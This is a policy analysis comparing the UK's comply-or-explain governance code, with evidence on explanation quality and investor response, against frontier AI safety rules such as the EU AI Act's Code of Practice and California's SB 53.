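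The FRC's model explanations are less satisfying in harder cases. In 2025 it paraphrased a weak explanation from a company that had not brought in an outside reviewer for its board. The company said its internal questionnaire was anonymous and it considered this sufficient. The FRC offered a more robust explanation, in which a board was due for an outside review in 2021 but decided in each of the next three years that a review would be of limited benefit because so many directors had changed. That board used an outside survey tool in the meantime and would decide in 2025 what to do next.

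That explanation is more informative, and a shareholder could form a view on it. But it describes a company that put off the same review for at least three years and still did not promise to hold one. The extra detail makes the departure easier to judge but no more justified. A regulator that rewarded detail alone would miss the difference, and an AI developer that postponed the same safety test with each new model could write the same kind of explanation.

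### How researchers have graded explanations

The FRC quantified the quality of explanations only once in its guidance. In its 2020 sample, it identified 74 departures and considered four of the explanations high quality, or about one in twenty. Sixteen companies declared a departure from Provision 9, and none gave a satisfying reason. FRC staff made these judgements by reading annual reports, and there is no published scoring scheme. Another reader might have passed a few more explanations, but even a much more generous one would have failed most of them.

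Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud had found much the same over a decade earlier. In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), they followed 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, the index of the 350 largest UK-listed companies, from 1998 to 2004. They assessed whether each company complied with the code's main provisions and, if not, how informative its reasons were. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that contained little information for shareholders.

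The European Commission also commissioned an EU-wide study from a group led by RiskMetrics, a firm that advised investors on governance. The *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance in the Member States* (2009) drew on 270 listed companies in 18 countries. Graders sorted companies by whether they gave no reason for a departure, only a general or limited reason, or a reason that was specific or showed that the departure was temporary. They found the explanation insufficient in more than 60% of cases. This finding was a main source of the Commission's concern about the quality of explanations, which led to its 2014 recommendation.

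David Seidl, Paul Sanderson and John Roberts (2013), in *Applying the 'Comply-or-Explain' Principle*, studied how 257 listed companies in the UK and Germany justified 715 reported departures from codes. They called a justification deficient if the company gave no reason, only described what it did instead, or used empty language. Other companies cited their own circumstances, such as their size or a period of transition. Some argued that the provision itself was ineffective or undesirable.

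Their scheme allows a type of argument that the FRC's criteria mostly leave out. The FRC wants companies to justify a departure by "the company's specific circumstances", but an AI developer may well believe that a provision is wrong for everyone, for instance because it relies on a test that doesn't measure the danger. Microsoft's case for qualitative thresholds is an argument on principle. It looks like boilerplate under the FRC's test, but a regulator would want to hear it because, if it is correct, it is a reason to change the code.

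*A Typology for Exploring the Quality of Explanations* (Philip Shrives and Niamh Brennan, 2015) breaks quality into separate characteristics instead of giving each explanation a single grade. This is useful because an explanation can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, the statement about the effective chair is brief and clear but contains no reason.

Reggy Hooghiemstra and Hans van Ees (2011) found in *Uniformity as Response to Soft Law* that Dutch listed companies tended to depart from the same provisions and justify it with similar arguments, although a code that lets each company adapt its governance should produce a variety of departures and reasons. Copying an explanation that nobody has objected to is safe for a company. It would be easy for AI developers too, because so few of them publish safety frameworks and each can read all the others.

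All of these researchers, like the FRC, graded the text of explanations. They could tell whether a reason was specific, but not whether it was true or whether the alternative arrangement worked. A company that invented a detailed and plausible reason would score well on every scale. This does limited damage in company law because shareholders can question the board and know most of the relevant facts. A well-written explanation from an AI developer would be much weaker evidence that its safeguards were adequate.

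### The trend since 2020

The reviews since 2020 give no count comparable to the four good explanations out of 74, so the FRC's remarks are the only evidence of whether quality has improved. In 2021 it found that most explanations still lacked supporting information or used boilerplate. In *Improvements in Corporate Governance reporting but many still falling short* (2022), the FRC welcomed the growing number of disclosed departures but said that too few companies explained them meaningfully. The following year's review, as quoted in FM magazine's *UK FRC*, found that some companies did not explain their departures and others gave only a timeline for compliance, without justifying the departure.

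The most favourable assessment came in November 2025, when the FRC (2025) said that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific explanations. It cited the example of a company with an executive chair, which had explained the chair's value to the business and the checks it had put in place. In 2026, when 39 companies departed from the code, the FRC again called the quality of explanations inconsistent.

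The gains of 2025 probably came from companies having fewer and simpler departures to explain, as many of that year's departures concerned audit committees and were temporary. The 2026 increase came in provisions on the chair and on board reviews, where companies have always explained themselves badly. This is a more likely explanation than a slip in standards in 2026. Either way, companies now usually say which provision they have departed from, but after more than thirty years of comply-or-explain the FRC is still asking them for better reasons.

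### Why boilerplate persists

The FRC thinks the main problem is that companies feel pressure to claim full compliance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC Annual Review of the UK Corporate Governance Code* (2020) reported the FRC's view that many companies had concentrated on strict compliance with the provisions, which gave little insight into how they were governed. Later that year, according to IAS Plus' *FRC disappointed with the response to the 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code* (2020), the FRC's chief executive, Jon Thompson, called much of the reporting formulaic. On this account, boards fear that investors and proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote, will mark them down for any departure, so they hide departures or describe them in language that is hard to criticise. The March 2026 guidance asks shareholders and their advisers not to favour strict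 compliance.

A rival explanation is that hardly anyone checks the reasons companies give. Auditors need not assess them, the FRC reads only a sample, and a company that publishes an empty explanation seldom faces consequences. Writing a good explanation takes effort and may reveal something awkward, so a board that expects no follow-up has little reason to write one. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2020), a blog post on a Financial Conduct Authority review of annual reports for 2016 to 2018, notes that some governance disclosures were boilerplate and did not change significantly from year to year. Companies would probably have revised them if someone had challenged them.

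The evidence suggests that each account explains a different failing. Pressure seems to explain why companies hide departures. The FRC found the highest rates of undisclosed departure under the provisions on pensions and directors' shareholdings. Investors had raised both matters with companies or voted on them, so admitting a departure there was likely to do companies the most harm.

But pressure explains the empty reasons much less well. In the 2020 review, none of the 16 companies that declared a departure from Provision 9 gave a satisfactory reason for it. In 2021 companies declared many more departures but did not explain them any better. If fear of disapproval were the main cause of boilerplate, explanations should have improved as companies became more willing to admit departures. Reporting improved instead on the points an outsider can check, namely whether a company has departed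 from the code and whether it has named the provision.

Encouraging AI developers to be open about departures would therefore probably produce more declarations but not better reasons, unless someone also had the job of reading the reasons and replying. In 2021 the FRC was preparing to become a new regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, and said it expected more powers to act against companies that departed from a provision without an effective explanation. In November 2026 it was still publishing its reviews as the FRC and still responding to poor explanations with guidance.

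## Whether investors act on the explanations

No UK regulator decides whether a company's reasons are good enough, so comply or explain relies on investors to reward good explanations and penalise bad ones. Suppose a company keeps its chair for twelve years. An investor would have to read the explanation, judge whether it justifies the departure, raise any doubts with the board, vote against directors if the answer is poor and, as a last resort, sell the shares. An investor who doesn't read the explanation may still vote against the chair because twelve years exceeds the recommended nine, in which case a company with excellent reasons would fare no better than one with none.

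### Reading and judging

Researchers cannot easily observe what investors read, so they look for effects of that reading on what companies write. In an early version of *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005) sorted 245 companies' departures from eight provisions by whether the company gave no explanation, a general one, or specific reasons that a reader could check.

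Companies' explanations did not improve from year to year, which suggests that investors were not reading them or were not objecting to the empty ones. A company typically kept the same kind of explanation until it switched to full compliance. The share of departures with no explanation at all stayed roughly constant, at about 17%. Most companies that stopped complying with a provision gave no reason. The researchers found only one that gave a specific, checkable reason for a departure that was more than temporary. They concluded that any shareholder pressure was pushing companies to comply and doing little to improve their explanations.

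A company might have privately given its largest shareholders satisfactory reasons for not complying. Arcot and colleagues accept that this would probably do no harm, but note that a company with convincing reasons could publish them at almost no cost, and that telling only some shareholders carries legal risks.

Changes in share ownership have probably made careful reading rarer since then. In the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, a former supporter of comply or explain at the asset manager Standard Life Investments argues that the method has passed its "sell-by date". The large index funds, which buy shares in all or most of the companies in a stock market index, invest in thousands of companies and have few staff to talk to them. A company that departs from any of the 41 provisions risks criticism from investors who have not studied its case, so most boards have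 little reason to depart from them.

### Engaging with the board

Investors who read an explanation may still take little interest in it while the company is making money. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, studied FTSE 100 companies with an established record of departing from the code and found a "prima facie link" between share price performance and investors' tolerance of departures. They suggested that investors relied on the share price because this was easier than comparing a company's governance arrangements with the code's.

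The finding is only suggestive, and they word it that way. They chose companies that repeatedly departed from the code, which left out any that investors had already pushed into complying. Investors might also reasonably take a rising share price as a sign that the board is doing its job.

The supermarket group Morrison, which Arcot and colleagues describe, shows the weakness of that reasoning. Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors. In 2004 it explained that its directors were mindful of the code and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company did well. Then it took over its rival Safeway, and in July 2004 it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more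 by September. By July 2005 its shares had lagged the FTSE 100 by nearly 40%.

Investors acted only after they had lost money, although the explanation had been just as poor in the good years. Independent directors are supposed to help prevent such losses, so the pressure came too late to serve the code's purpose. A safety provision is also meant to prevent harm, and investors could learn even less from a developer's revenue about whether departing from the provision was safe.

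### Voting and the proxy advisers

UK shareholders can vote only for or against directors, not on an explanation. They can also abstain, but this does not count as a vote in law. According to the trade magazine StrategicRISK, institutions cast most of the votes, and many follow proxy advisers' recommendations. The magazine adds that these advisers handle so many resolutions that their advice can lack nuance, and that some boards willing to explain a departure find it practically impossible to reach the investors concerned.

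According to its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, Glass Lewis, one of the main advisers, covers more than 30,000 shareholder meetings a year for clients that together manage over $40 trillion. That is about 120 meetings per working day. It relies only on public information, so a private assurance to a large shareholder does not affect its advice. Its policy says it takes a rounded view of each board and does not apply the code mechanically, but it treats departures from the code very differently depending on the provision.

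| Departure from the UK code | Glass Lewis' usual advice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors do not all stand for election every year | Accepts a clear and reasonable explanation; may oppose one or more directors if the explanation is inadequate |
| An executive becomes chair, or a former executive does | In the first year, opposes the chair of the nomination committee, or the senior independent director, unless the board gives an adequate justification |
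| An executive chairs the board and there is no senior independent director | Opposes the chair of the nomination committee |
| A non-executive director has served more than nine years | Treats the director as not independent unless the board confirms that they still are |
| A director who is not independent sits on the audit or pay committee | Opposes that director |

The quality of an explanation matters most for annual elections and for the appointment of an executive as chair. It matters least for membership of the audit and pay committees, because the guidelines don't provide for accepting an explanation there, although the word "typically" allows some exceptions. For long-serving directors, a simple assurance from the board may be enough, but the FRC criticises similar statements as boilerplate.

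The rule on executive chairs also gives boards little incentive to keep explaining. After the first year, a company with a senior independent director no longer risks a negative recommendation solely because an executive chairs its board. That may be one reason companies explain continuing departures so poorly.

### The FRC's complaint

When the Financial Reporting Council published its new guidance on 16 March 2026, it said companies habitually claim full compliance because they, investors and their advisers share a culture of suspicion towards departures. It encouraged investors and advisers to treat departures positively in their voting policies, especially where the explanation is informative, and to allow for alternatives in those policies.

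This complaint dates back to at least November 2005, when the chairman of the publisher Informa wrote to the *Financial Times* that some shareholder organisations ignored explanations, and that companies that did not comply with every provision faced criticism.

Glass Lewis' guidelines support the FRC's complaint only in part, because the adviser accepts reasons for some departures. But its latest changes tightened its policy. It now typically opposes the chair of an audit or pay committee that is too small, where it used to recommend abstaining. It also opposes the chair of the nomination committee if fewer than 40% of the board are "gender diverse directors" and there are no mitigating circumstances. Glass Lewis published the guidelines in December 2025, before the FRC made its request, so its 2027 policy will be a better test of whether the request had any effect.

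Companies also have to satisfy several bodies besides Glass Lewis. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Guidance from bodies representing institutional investors* lists four that issue voting guidelines: the advisers ISS and PIRC, the Investment Association and Pensions UK. A board that wants to depart from a provision has to consider how each body will react, which a board that complies can usually avoid.

The FRC's one other means of influence is the Stewardship Code, a voluntary code for investors and the firms that serve them. Professional Pensions' *FRC overhauls the Investor Stewardship Code* reported that the latest edition is the first with specific principles for proxy advisers. But 2026 is a transition year in which the FRC will not remove any existing signatory after it applies, so an adviser that disregards departures faces little risk for now.

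### Selling, and what share prices show

Selling is often impractical for the largest investors. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, notes that investment policies or contracts may prevent them from selling, and that selling a large block of shares can cause a substantial loss. An index fund has to keep a company's shares as long as the company stays in the index. But if enough other investors sold their shares in companies with poor explanations, the share prices would fall and boards would notice.

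Arcot and colleagues tested whether investors were acting on the explanations. A portfolio of companies that complied with the code or gave specific explanations for departing from it earned 5% a year more than a portfolio of companies that departed and gave general explanations or none. Among companies of similar size and with a similar ratio of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12% a year. Companies that departed with specific explanations earned about the same as those that complied.

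The researchers took the gap as evidence that few investors were using the explanations, not that the market was penalising bad ones. If investors had marked down the poor explainers as soon as their reports appeared, the price would have dropped at once and later buyers would have earned normal returns. Instead, the gap lasted for years. The result is weakened because the researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

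Sridhar Arcot and Valentina Bruno studied the question again in a later working paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*. According to a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 web links*, companies that departed from the code because of genuine circumstances "outperform all others", including those that complied. The two papers differ on whether a well-explained departure beats compliance or only equals it, but both suggest that the number of departures is a poor guide to how well a company is run.

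*Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime* (Luo and Salterio, 2014) looked at the value of companies in Canada, whose code contains 47 recommended practices. It gave a company no points for a practice that the company neither adopted nor explained, one point for adopting it, and two for explaining an alternative that achieves the same aim. A company that adopted all 47 practices would score 47, while one that adopted 42 and explained alternatives to the other five would score 52.

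Companies with higher scores had a clearly higher Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. The link with return on equity, a measure of profit, was weak. Both links weakened or disappeared when Luo and Salterio scored companies in the usual way, which treats every departure as a failure. Explanations therefore contain information that a simple count of compliance misses. But Luo and Salterio's own scoring assumes that an explained departure is better than compliance, and the result does not show that investors read the explanations. Well-run companies may both be worth more and write better reports.

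*Governance disclosure quality and market valuation of firms in UK and Germany* reports a similar result for 120 companies between 2007 and 2011. Companies that scored higher on its index, which combines compliance with the quality of explanations, had higher market values. The abstract reports this only for the UK, while the introduction reports it for both countries, so the German result is less certain. In the earlier research it reviews on compliance alone, some studies found that companies that complied more performed better, others found that they performed worse, and Schultz, Tan and Walsh (2010) and Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012) found no relationship. One suggested reason for the disagreement is that many studies do not account for the possible effect of performance on governance, which MacNeil and Li described.

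Even the Canadian evidence is mixed. *Does corporate governance matter after all* found that Canadian companies with better governance had lower stock returns after the 2008 financial crisis. It concludes that the market does not enforce good governance, so self-regulation is unlikely to work. But lower returns are ambiguous, because investors who had already paid more for well-governed companies would also earn less on them later.

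None of these studies observed an investor buying or selling because of an explanation. They suggest that the text of an explanation can help distinguish well-run companies from others, but they give little reason to think investors use it for this.

### When the audience works

Investors seem to supervise companies best when one of them owns a large stake. Arcot and Bruno found in *Corporate Governance and Ownership* that companies with a dominant shareholder were more likely to depart from the code but performed no worse. Their explanation is that the code relies mostly on the board to monitor managers, and board monitoring matters less when a large shareholder already does the job.

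The paper on the UK and Germany supports the same conclusion. German companies with large non-institutional shareholders performed better, while in both countries large institutional holdings were associated with lower market values. The paper attributes this to institutions spreading their money over many companies and watching each one less closely. Institutions may also have bought more shares in companies whose market values were already low, which weakens this evidence.

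Glass Lewis makes a similar assumption. It does not expect a company to have an independent chair or a board that is at least half independent if one shareholder has more than half of the votes, but it still wants a fully independent audit committee.

A dominant shareholder can question managers directly and hardly needs a published explanation. The small shareholders who do need it have little influence, and the dominant shareholder may be the one they need protection from. This is why the FCA does not let a company give an explanation instead of meeting the requirement to be independent of a controlling shareholder.

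Dispersed investors have been effective when they could easily check a company's practice, as with executives' pensions, where they only had to compare two percentages. In that case too, investors got companies to adopt the practice the code recommends, but there is no sign that they got better explanations from the companies that held out.

Investors act most reliably when they have large stakes, understand the subject and stand to lose money if a departure from the code goes wrong. An AI developer's investors could be few and well informed and still lack that financial incentive, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

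### Keay's case for a regulator

Andrew Keay, a law professor at the University of Leeds, asked who should judge explanations if investors do not. He raised the possibility of giving a public body the power to determine whether companies are complying with the code and, if not, whether their explanations are adequate. His notes on shareholders' remedies help explain why shareholders often do not challenge poor explanations themselves. A shareholder without a substantial stake or like-minded allies is unlikely to have much effect, and one with a small holding may not think monitoring worth the effort. Suing on the company's behalf requires a court's permission, which is hard to get.

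A regulator would not have to punish every weak explanation. Keay refers to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and moves to sanctions only if a firm resists.

In its consultation paper *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011), the European Commission asked how to improve companies' explanations and the monitoring of them. The FRC opposed giving regulators the power to intervene when they considered an explanation inadequate, because it feared they would usurp shareholders' right to decide whether an explanation was acceptable (Hamilton, *UK regulator endorses comply or explain*, 2011). It added that nobody should even consider such a power until each market had agreed on what counts as an explanation. In its *Action Plan*, the German think tank cep objected more broadly that official monitoring undermines a principle based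 on self-determination.

The worry is that the code would become law without a legislature passing it. Once a regulator had rejected a few reasons for keeping a chair past nine years, companies would treat those decisions as precedents, and most would stop trying to depart from the code. MacNeil and Li might not object, since they concluded that the benefits of the code's flexibility were overstated and that company law could absorb the code.

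This objection is strong against a regulator that judges reasons but much weaker against one that checks facts. If a company claims full compliance although its chair has served for 20 years, a regulator that corrects the claim gives shareholders the information they need and leaves the decision to them. The FRC's demand for an agreed definition is also weaker in the UK now that the FRC has published its own criteria for a good explanation.

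According to the Singapore Institute of Directors, Singapore's stock exchange hired KPMG to examine the annual reports of more than 550 companies and planned to work individually with those that fell short. The exchange also intended to use new powers, including fines and denying access to the market, against companies that failed to "comply or explain" properly. Some observers called this "comply or face the music". A company that departed from the code and explained itself properly would still have met the requirement, but the criticism suggests that companies may see a threat to their freedom to depart even when the regulator is targeting missing or empty explanations.

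There are options between leaving everything to investors and giving a regulator the final say. The *Response to the European Commission's action plan on company law* (2013) supports strong monitoring of whether companies comply or give a good explanation, as an alternative to binding rules on governance itself. Arcot and colleagues proposed treating each provision separately. For each one, they compared how often departing companies gave a specific reason, which shows that the flexibility is useful, with how often they gave none, which shows that companies are abusing it. For the provisions on the proportion of non-executive directors and on their independence, departing companies gave no reason more often than a specific one, and at least 95% of companies already complied. They suggested that little would be lost by making those two provisions compulsory. A regulator could run the same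 test on an AI safety code after a few years of reports, if enough developers were subject to it.

The UK does not seem to be moving towards Keay's proposal. Legal 500's *Corporate Governance Key Updates* (2026) describes a government consultation, due to close on 30 November 2026, that covers governance disclosures and aims to reduce companies' administrative burdens. Keay also mentions a cheaper idea from the legal scholar Eva Micheler, an online service where companies are reviewed and rated. If the service covered explanations, each investor would not have to read all of them, but companies might then write to get good ratings, much as they now write for the proxy advisers.

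## Where frontier AI rules already ask for reasons

Several laws already require frontier AI developers to give reasons for some of their safety decisions, but none is a complete comply-or-explain rule. In each, the code, the compliance statement, the explanation or the audience is missing or works differently than in company law. The audience differs most, because developers usually explain themselves to a regulator that can fine them, and the public often never sees the explanations.

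### The EU AI Act and its optional code

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, developers must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

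Article 55 covers only models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. According to METR, these duties usually apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

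These duties cannot be waived. The EU Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet them, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission (2025) and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 55 a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

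This arrangement resembles the two layers of the UK code, with the Act's duties in place of the principles and the Code's measures in place of the provisions. But the test for a departure is stricter. A British company's reasons have to satisfy only its shareholders, whereas an AI developer has to show that its alternative still complies with the law.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers that have not signed the Code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. Under the Code, for example, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most tests of a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that gave its testers ten days would have to disclose this in a gap analysis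 and argue that ten were enough.

A thorough gap analysis would contain most of what the FRC wants from a good explanation. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and the gap analysis is only an example of how to meet them. A developer could describe its own measures favourably and leave the AI Office to work out what was missing, which is the weakness of apply and explain.

The public would not see the analysis either. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers that have not signed must submit their reports through EU SEND, a platform that keeps documents confidential. Outsiders can learn which companies have not signed but not how they justify their alternatives.

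### The cost of staying outside the Code

The European Commission (2025) says developers that have not signed the Code can expect more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they adhere to the Code, and it may treat the commitments they have implemented as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.

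Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's own objectives. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* (2025), a law firm's summary, therefore overstates the protection when it calls the Code the only existing safe harbour. The Commission also regards the Code as a temporary tool until European standards are ready, and only those standards will give developers a legal presumption that they comply.

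The FRC asks investors not to penalise companies for departing from its code, whereas the Commission has announced that departures will attract more scrutiny. A regulator can reasonably ask more questions when it has less information. But the Commission's policy may have the same effect as investors' suspicion of departures in the UK. A developer might sign to avoid the extra attention and then understate where it falls short.

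Developers had asked to pick and choose parts of the Code, according to PYMNTS, while many in the creative industries feared that they would drop the copyright chapter. The guidelines let developers opt out of whole chapters, but those that do lose the benefits of signing for that subject. The guidelines do not mention opting out of single measures. A company that objects to one safety measure must therefore follow it, use an alternative that the text allows or opt out of the whole chapter.

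A signature is also weaker than a compliance statement, because a signatory promises future conduct while a British company reports every year on what it did. No measure in the safety and security chapter requires signatories to publish a statement that they have followed the chapter.

### Meta and xAI

Two developers have declined all or part of the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He added that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about over-reach (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*).

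By the FRC's criteria, this is a poor explanation. In the quoted remarks, Kaplan does not identify a measure that Meta rejects, describe an alternative or address the risks of omitting it. The remarks explain why Meta did not sign, but Article 55 requires Meta to show how it complies.

His second objection could still matter, because a developer has no legal duty to follow a measure that goes beyond the Act, or to offer an equivalent. But Meta did not list the measures it had in mind, so readers cannot tell whether the objection concerns a minor reporting rule or the tests for biological weapons. With a list, the Commission could have defended or amended those measures.

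Meta does not appear to have published a gap analysis, and no rule requires it to. Outsiders could compare its published safety framework with the Code, but the guidelines expect Meta to make that comparison itself. Any report it has sent to the AI Office is confidential.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said on the social network X in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code harmed innovation, and that the copyright provisions were over-reach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, and it does not seem to have published an account of how it does so. On severe risks, xAI is in the same position as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which METR also lists as signatories.

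Meta is therefore the better test of "alternative adequate means" on safety. The test may take some time, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. Even then, the public might learn the result only if the Commission acted against Meta.

### Departures that signatories may explain

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have some freedom to depart from its methods. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts chaired the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which calls for several kinds of explanation.

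The cybersecurity rules come closest to comply or explain. An appendix pairs each security objective with a listed way of achieving it. For example, the listed method for preventing unauthorised access to a model's weights in storage or transit includes strong encryption, with the keys kept on a dedicated security chip. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may choose another method, for instance because its infrastructure is different, if that method achieves the same objective. The signatory must also justify its choice in its Model Report, the document on each model's risks and safeguards that signatories send to the AI Office.

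In the UK code's terms, the objective is a principle and the encryption method is a provision. The objective is much more specific than most UK principles, so a reader can test the alternative against it. Secrecy is also easier to defend here, because a public account of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them.

The rule on outside testers gives signatories less freedom. Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must test a model unless one of two conditions applies:

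- **A similarly safe or safer model.** Its scores on suitable benchmarks do not exceed those of a model already accepted as safe, and the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- **No qualified evaluator.** The developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone adequately qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

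A signatory that uses no outside evaluator must show in the Model Report that one of the conditions applied. It cannot argue that its own tests were good enough, which is how the British company defended reviewing its board with an internal questionnaire. Limiting the acceptable reasons in advance prevents this kind of boilerplate.

Use of the second condition could still become routine. The Commission has acknowledged that external evaluation is a developing field and plans to take this into account when it enforces the Act. Before each release, a developer could issue a public call, find nobody who met its security requirements and use the exemption. Each justification would be true, but the developer's models would go without independent tests. The AI Office could notice the pattern by comparing the reports.

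The Code also allows flexibility on risk thresholds for only some risks. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for four subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A developer that prefers purely qualitative judgement can therefore use it for, say, a public health risk unconnected with weapons, but it must set tiers for biological weapons whatever explanation it offers.

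Recital (f) is more general. In it, the code's signatories recognise that demonstrating equal or better safety by other, more efficient means advances the state of the art and merits "consideration for wider adoption". A recital states a principle for interpreting the text and creates no right to ignore a measure. But this one lets developers argue that a provision is wrong for everyone, as David Seidl and his colleagues found some companies doing in their reports. That argument could lead to a better code under recital (f), while in the UK it serves only to excuse the company that makes it.

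Signatories that rely on a particular best practice or a more innovative method to show that they follow the chapter must also keep a justification for choosing it. They have to send the justification to the AI Office only if the office asks for it.

### Reasons for releasing a model

Signatories also have to explain the decision to release a model, even if they have followed every measure. Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions that would make them unacceptable, and describe how the company made the decision, including any part outsiders played. The last two requirements match two of the best features of the company-law guidance, which also covers how a company reached its decision and what might make it reconsider.

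The timing is also better than in company law, where explanations appear in the annual report. A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, but the signatory must still provide an interim report with the justification by the original deadline.

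The report may still arrive on the day of release. The AI Office does not have to approve the model first, so it might not notice a bad justification until people are already using the model. If anyone can download the model's weights, it would then be too late to recall them.

The public gets less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken a safeguard.

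### Who receives the adherence assessment

Measure 1.3 comes closest in the Code to requiring developers to explain departures from their own frameworks. It covers two kinds of explanation, each with different readers.

The first is a changelog. Whenever a signatory updates its framework, it must record how and why, with a version number and date. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to each update within five business days of the signatory confirming it, so the AI Office routinely receives these reasons.

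The second is a periodic assessment of the framework, which a signatory carries out every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework or its adherence to it has been materially undermined. A serious incident could provide such grounds. As part of the assessment, the signatory must record any instances since the last one in which it did not follow the framework, and the reasons for them. If there is a risk of further lapses, it must also make a plan to correct the problem.

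On paper, the assessment is a good explanation. It names the departure, gives reasons and may include a remedy, and the developer must actively look for departures. But no measure obliges the developer to send the assessment to anyone. Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates, and neither the required contents of the Model Report nor the rules on publication include the assessment. The only reader the chapter links to it is the board of a smaller company, which might approve it as part of its oversight.

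Suppose a developer's framework promises a certain test before every release, and the developer skips the test once because it is in a hurry. The next assessment should record the omission and the reason, but the developer can keep that record internal. If the developer then removes the test from its framework, the AI Office will receive a changelog with a reason for the change. The developer might write that the test was no longer useful, without mentioning the release that skipped it.

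The AI Office can still ask for the assessment. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show on request that they follow the chapter, and this probably covers the assessment. Article 91 of the Act also lets the Commission request information. A standing request for every signatory's assessment would close most of the gap without changing the Code. Otherwise the AI Office would need a reason to suspect a departure before asking, perhaps a report from an employee through its online whistleblower tool.

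### Fines under the AI Act

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Under Article 101 it can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* shows that the Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the Act in 2026, kept the 3% limit. That year the Commission also adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 under the Act's articles on model evaluations and fines. It does not appear to have announced a fine under Article 101.

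Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* reproduces the grounds for fining a developer that acts intentionally or negligently. They include breaking the Act's rules, refusing to give the Commission access to a model, and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer can therefore be fined for a false explanation as well as for an inadequate safeguard. If the Commission finds the alternative inadequate, it can also ask the developer to take specific measures, including recalling the model.

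Under the AI Act, the Commission both judges a company's explanation and investigates the company. No reader of a British compliance statement has comparable powers. The system therefore depends heavily on the AI Office's capacity to do both. This arrangement is also close to the one the FRC opposed in 2011, in which a regulator's view of an explanation replaces that of shareholders. The FRC's objection is weaker here because many of the people an unsafe model could harm hold no shares in its developer.

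### California and New York

The American state laws apply to a developer's own framework, not to an outside code, and explaining a breach of that framework does not excuse it.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. METR explains that each must publish a frontier AI framework covering subjects such as its risk assessments, use of third parties and model weight security. It must follow the framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that, compared with 3% or more under the AI Act.

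California's SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). It sets no standard for the justification. The requirement is narrower than the EU Code of Practice's changelog, which covers every update. But the justification is public, so anyone who kept the old version can check the reasons against what changed.

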